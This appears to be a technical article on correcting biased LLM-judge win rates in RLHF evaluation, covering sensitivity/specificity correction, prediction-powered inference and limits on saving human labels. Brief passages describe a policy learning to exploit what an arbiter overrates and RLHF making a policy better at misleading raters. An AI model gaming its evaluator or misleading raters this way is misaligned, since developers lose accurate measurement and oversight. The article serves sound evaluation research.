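Suppose an arbiter compares a policy with its starting model on 1,000 pairs of outputs. People would prefer the policy's output in 400 of them, so its true win rate is 40%. The arbiter agrees with people on 90% of those 400 pairs, but on only 70% of the 600 where people prefer the starting model's output.

| | People prefer the policy | People prefer the starting model | Total |
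|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter chooses the policy | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| Arbiter chooses the starting model | 40 | 420 | 460 |

The win rate from the arbiter is 54%, so RLHF seems to have improved the model, although people think it made the model worse. Overall agreement is still 78%.

The arbiter picks the wrong winner because most of its mistakes favour the policy. An arbiter that was right on 78% of both kinds of pair would have the same agreement rate, but it would report a win rate of 44% and pick the right winner.

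Higher agreement makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement, a true win rate of 45% could therefore appear as 55%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would require more than 99% agreement on every model.

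Dorner and his co-authors also used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU. Llama gets 79% of the questions right, but its key got the ranking of the top ten models badly wrong. The key counts a correct answer as wrong wherever Llama made a mistake, which lowers the scores of models that know more than Llama.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The 90% in the example is the arbiter's **sensitivity**, the share of the policy's true wins that it recognises. The 70% is its **specificity**, the share of the policy's true losses that it recognises. (If the policy is Model A, AutoSxS reports sensitivity as "recall", and specificity follows from the same four counts.) The reported win rate combines correct wins and false wins:

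reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 40%.

The arbiter gets 30% of the losses wrong, so it would report a win rate of 30% for a policy that never won. It would report 90% for a policy that always won. The numerator is the distance from the bottom of this range to the reported rate (24 points), and the denominator is the length of the range (60 points). The reported rate is 40% of the way up, so the true win rate is 40%. An evenly matched policy would get a reported win rate of 60%, so a rate between 50% and 60% from this arbiter means that the policy lost more often than it won.

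Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to arbiters and give a confidence interval. Its approximate standard error is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the reported rate on n pairs and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ labelled pairs that the policy won, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ labelled pairs that it lost.

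The denominator is zero if the arbiter chooses the policy equally often whether or not people do, in which case its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. When the denominator is close to zero, small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity cause large errors in the corrected win rate. In the example, estimating specificity as 65% instead of 70% lowers the corrected win rate from 40% to 35%. A weaker arbiter, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 54%, would report 51.6% for the same policy, and the same five-point error would lower its corrected win rate from 40% to 7%.

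### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the arbiter's average error directly and doesn't divide by anything close to zero. Suppose the developer has 2,000 pairs with only the arbiter's verdicts, plus 200 pairs that people have judged too, chosen at random from the same collection. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Average the arbiter's verdicts on the large set.** It chooses the policy on 54% of the 2,000 pairs.
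2. **Find the average human-minus-arbiter difference on the labelled set.** People choose the policy on 90 of the 200 pairs (45%) and the arbiter on 114 (57%), so the difference is −12 points.
3. **Add the two.** The estimate is 54% − 12 points = 42%.

The result is lower than the 45% from the human labels alone. The arbiter favoured the policy slightly more often on the labelled pairs than on the large set, which suggests that the policy happened to do better than usual on the labelled pairs.

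For the confidence interval, give each labelled pair a difference of +1 if only the people chose the policy, −1 if only the arbiter did, and 0 if they agreed. In this sample, there are 9 pairs with +1, 33 with −1 and 158 with 0. The variance of these differences is 42/200 − 0.12² = 0.196, so:

standard error = √(0.54 × 0.46/2,000 + 0.196/200) = 3.3 points

The 95% interval is 42% plus or minus 6.5 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so even unlimited arbiter verdicts would only shrink the margin to 6.1 points.

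A refinement called PPI++ gives the arbiter a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (arbiter's rate on the large set − arbiter's rate on labelled pairs)

With λ = 1, this is the three-step calculation above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the arbiter. The software chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor arbiter gets little weight. Here the best λ is about 0.55. The methods give these results for the same data:

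| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter alone, 2,000 pairs | 54.0% | 51.8–56.2% |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 45.0% | 38.1–51.9% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 40.0% | 29.8–50.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 42.0% | 35.5–48.5% |
| PPI++ | 43.3% | 37.7–49.0% |

The true win rate is still 40%, and only the arbiter's own interval misses it. That interval is also the narrowest, so it looks the most precise. We can't tell which model is better from the human labels alone, but both versions of prediction-powered inference show that the policy is worse.

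The sensitivity and specificity correction happens to be exactly right here, but its interval is wide. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples, unless the arbiter is perfect. Prediction-powered inference can also handle ties by counting each one as half a win, while the sensitivity and specificity correction needs a larger table of error rates.

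### How often the intervals contain the true win rate

Researchers test these methods by measuring coverage, the share of repeated trials in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

Lee and colleagues simulated an arbiter with the same 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test pairs and 200 labelled ones. They tried 21 true rates between 0 and 100%, running 10,000 trials at each. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the rates tested. This arbiter overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it, so its errors cancel out only at 75%. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested.

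Chen and his co-authors tested real arbiters on Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. In each of 1,000 trials, they kept the human labels for a random 10% of the votes, used only an arbiter's verdicts for the rest, and computed 90% intervals. Coverage for the uncorrected intervals ranged from nearly perfect to zero. It was zero for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on the comparison with Qwen3-235B, and for GPT-4o-mini on one other comparison.

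In the Qwen comparison, people preferred Claude 45.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of about 64% and a specificity of about 50%. By the formula above, its judgments would give Claude a win rate of about 56%, so it would pick the wrong winner.

PPI++ had close to the intended coverage in all six tests, but its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula would give intervals of 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so using the arbiters doesn't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed here. The sensitivity and specificity correction had 100% coverage, but only because its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless for a win rate.

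That correction did better with somewhat more labels. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena, again with 10% of the pairs labelled. The intervals had 95–99% coverage and were 18 to 27 points wide.

### Why false positives can peak at high agreement

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no real difference to test whether the correction can be skipped when the arbiter agrees closely with people. At the usual 5% significance level, a sound test should find a false difference in about 5% of these comparisons.

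For scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80–0.90 on several standard measures, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to normal only when agreement rose above 0.99. This is probably because random errors make the scores noisy, which hides bias. An arbiter with few random errors agrees better with people, but any remaining bias is easier to mistake for a real difference.

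The pattern is different for a choice between two options, as in a win rate, where the risk of a false positive falls as Cohen's kappa rises but doesn't disappear. In one case, a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false positive rate of about 37%. Suppose the policy and the model it's compared with are equally good, and an arbiter agrees with people on 90.5% of pairs but makes all its mistakes in the policy's favour. Its kappa is 0.81, and the measured win rate is 59.5%. With 400 pairs, a standard significance test would nearly always find the policy better.

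Arawjo also found a false positive in real data. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Weighted kappa between the judges' average scores and the human raters' scores was 0.66. The judges' scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores did not (p = 0.47).

With 30 random human labels per topic, prediction-powered inference removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Over 300 different draws of those labels, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as with the human labels alone.

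### Why a calibration made before RLHF may fail

All of these corrections assume that the labelled pairs are representative of the rest. It is therefore risky to measure an arbiter's sensitivity and specificity once, before RLHF, and reuse them for every checkpoint, because RLHF can train the policy to produce exactly what the arbiter overrates.

Suppose the arbiter's specificity was 70% before RLHF. The policy then learns to write longer answers, which the arbiter rates higher, and specificity drops to 50% while sensitivity stays at 90%. If the true win rate is 40%, the measured win rate is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 66%. Correcting this with the old specificity gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 60%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the policy wins most comparisons. Correcting it with the new specificity gives the true 40%.

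*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this failure with real models. Two arbiters graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. For the arbiter Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the correct ranking.

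PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. On maths questions, where the two models were practically equal, using shared error rates again produced a false winner. The arbiters' error rates on those questions had not differed clearly between the models, so checking for a difference doesn't guarantee that sharing error rates is safe.

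*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes a test for whether the relationship between an arbiter's scores and human judgements still holds after the policy changes. Fiedler notes that checking whether this relationship is stable requires labels for each model, which reduces the expected saving. For RLHF, the simplest solution is to label new pairs from the checkpoint that matters most.

The choice of prompts to label also matters. Suppose the arbiter's error rates stay at their original values, but people labelled easier prompts, so the policy wins 60% of the labelled pairs and only 40% of the rest. The arbiter reports a 66% win rate on the labelled pairs, so the average difference between the human and arbiter labels is −6 points. Adding this to the arbiter's 54% on the other pairs gives 48%, but the true win rate there is 40%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give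 40%, which is its main advantage. This no longer holds if the arbiter's error rates are different on the easier prompts.

Random sampling avoids this problem. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and advises against using them to improve the arbiter's prompt. If a developer rewrites the prompt after reading where the arbiter and the human labels disagree, the arbiter will agree with humans more often on the labeled pairs than on the others, and the correction will be too small.

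A small sample can also make an arbiter look perfect. If the arbiter matches people on all 30 labelled pairs, prediction-powered inference treats it as having no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to each condition, with the arbiter wrong in one direction in the first and in the opposite direction in the second, and disclosing them.

### How many human labels an arbiter can save

An arbiter can make human labels more informative, but only by a limited amount. If ρ is the correlation between the arbiter's choices and people's, Dorner and colleagues prove that labels combined with arbiter verdicts are at most as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels alone. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses random samples of two-way judgements, however many verdicts the arbiter gives. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.36, so 2,000 arbiter verdicts make the 200 labels as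 informative as about 300 labels alone, and more verdicts could never raise that figure above 314.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that an arbiter reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose people prefer a policy on 90% of pairs, and an arbiter picks the policy on a random 90% of pairs. They agree on 82% of pairs and the arbiter's win rate is correct, but its choices have zero correlation with the human ones. To confirm the win rate, the developer needs as many human labels as they would without the arbiter.

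The same paper's main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the arbiter's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates. In that case, an arbiter can at best halve the number of human labels needed. On a test with right answers, the score is the model's accuracy, so the limit applies when the arbiter is no better at judging the answers than the model is at producing them.

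The limit applies to a win rate when the model wins at least as often as the arbiter agrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives a likely example. People preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of its 5,360 comparisons, so always choosing that model would have matched them 76% of the time. The arbiter, GPT-5.2, matched people on 68% of the dataset.

Most RLHF comparisons are closer than this, so the 1/(1 − ρ²) formula is a better guide. If the true win rate is 50% and sensitivity equals specificity, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 70% agreement, roughly what GPT-4 achieved on evenly matched models in MT-Bench, ρ² is 0.16. The arbiter could then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 16%, so a test that needs 780 human comparisons without the arbiter would need about 655 with it. Halving the number of human comparisons would require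 about 85% agreement.

The savings in experiments were also modest. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as the arbiter on MT-Bench, combining its verdicts with human labels was never as useful as having twice as many human labels. On MMLU, where the arbiters gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the combination reached that level only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The paper also cites a 2018 study that corrected older automatic metrics, a group that includes ROUGE and BLEU, and gained only about 10%.

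Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the arbiter makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from twofold to fourfold. Using the arbiter's probabilities instead of its final choices also helps somewhat.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that an arbiter is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, when adding it is as useful as having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Below 0.2, it is better to use the human labels alone or improve the arbiter.

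### Errors in the human labels

The correction estimates what the people who supplied the labels would have chosen, including their mistakes. Suppose a policy writes a confident but false answer, and the arbiter rejects it for the error but the raters accept it. Prediction-powered inference will count this as a mistake by the arbiter and raise the policy's win rate. If RLHF has made the policy better at misleading people, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the corrected win rate could be less accurate than the raw one.

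Labels from experts with enough time would reduce this problem, and a correction needs relatively few such labels. The method also works without an LLM, since Dorner and colleagues' results apply to any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers. A developer could collect 2,000 quick votes from crowdworkers, have experts judge 200 randomly chosen pairs of the same kind, and add the average expert-minus-crowdworker difference to the crowdworkers' win rate.
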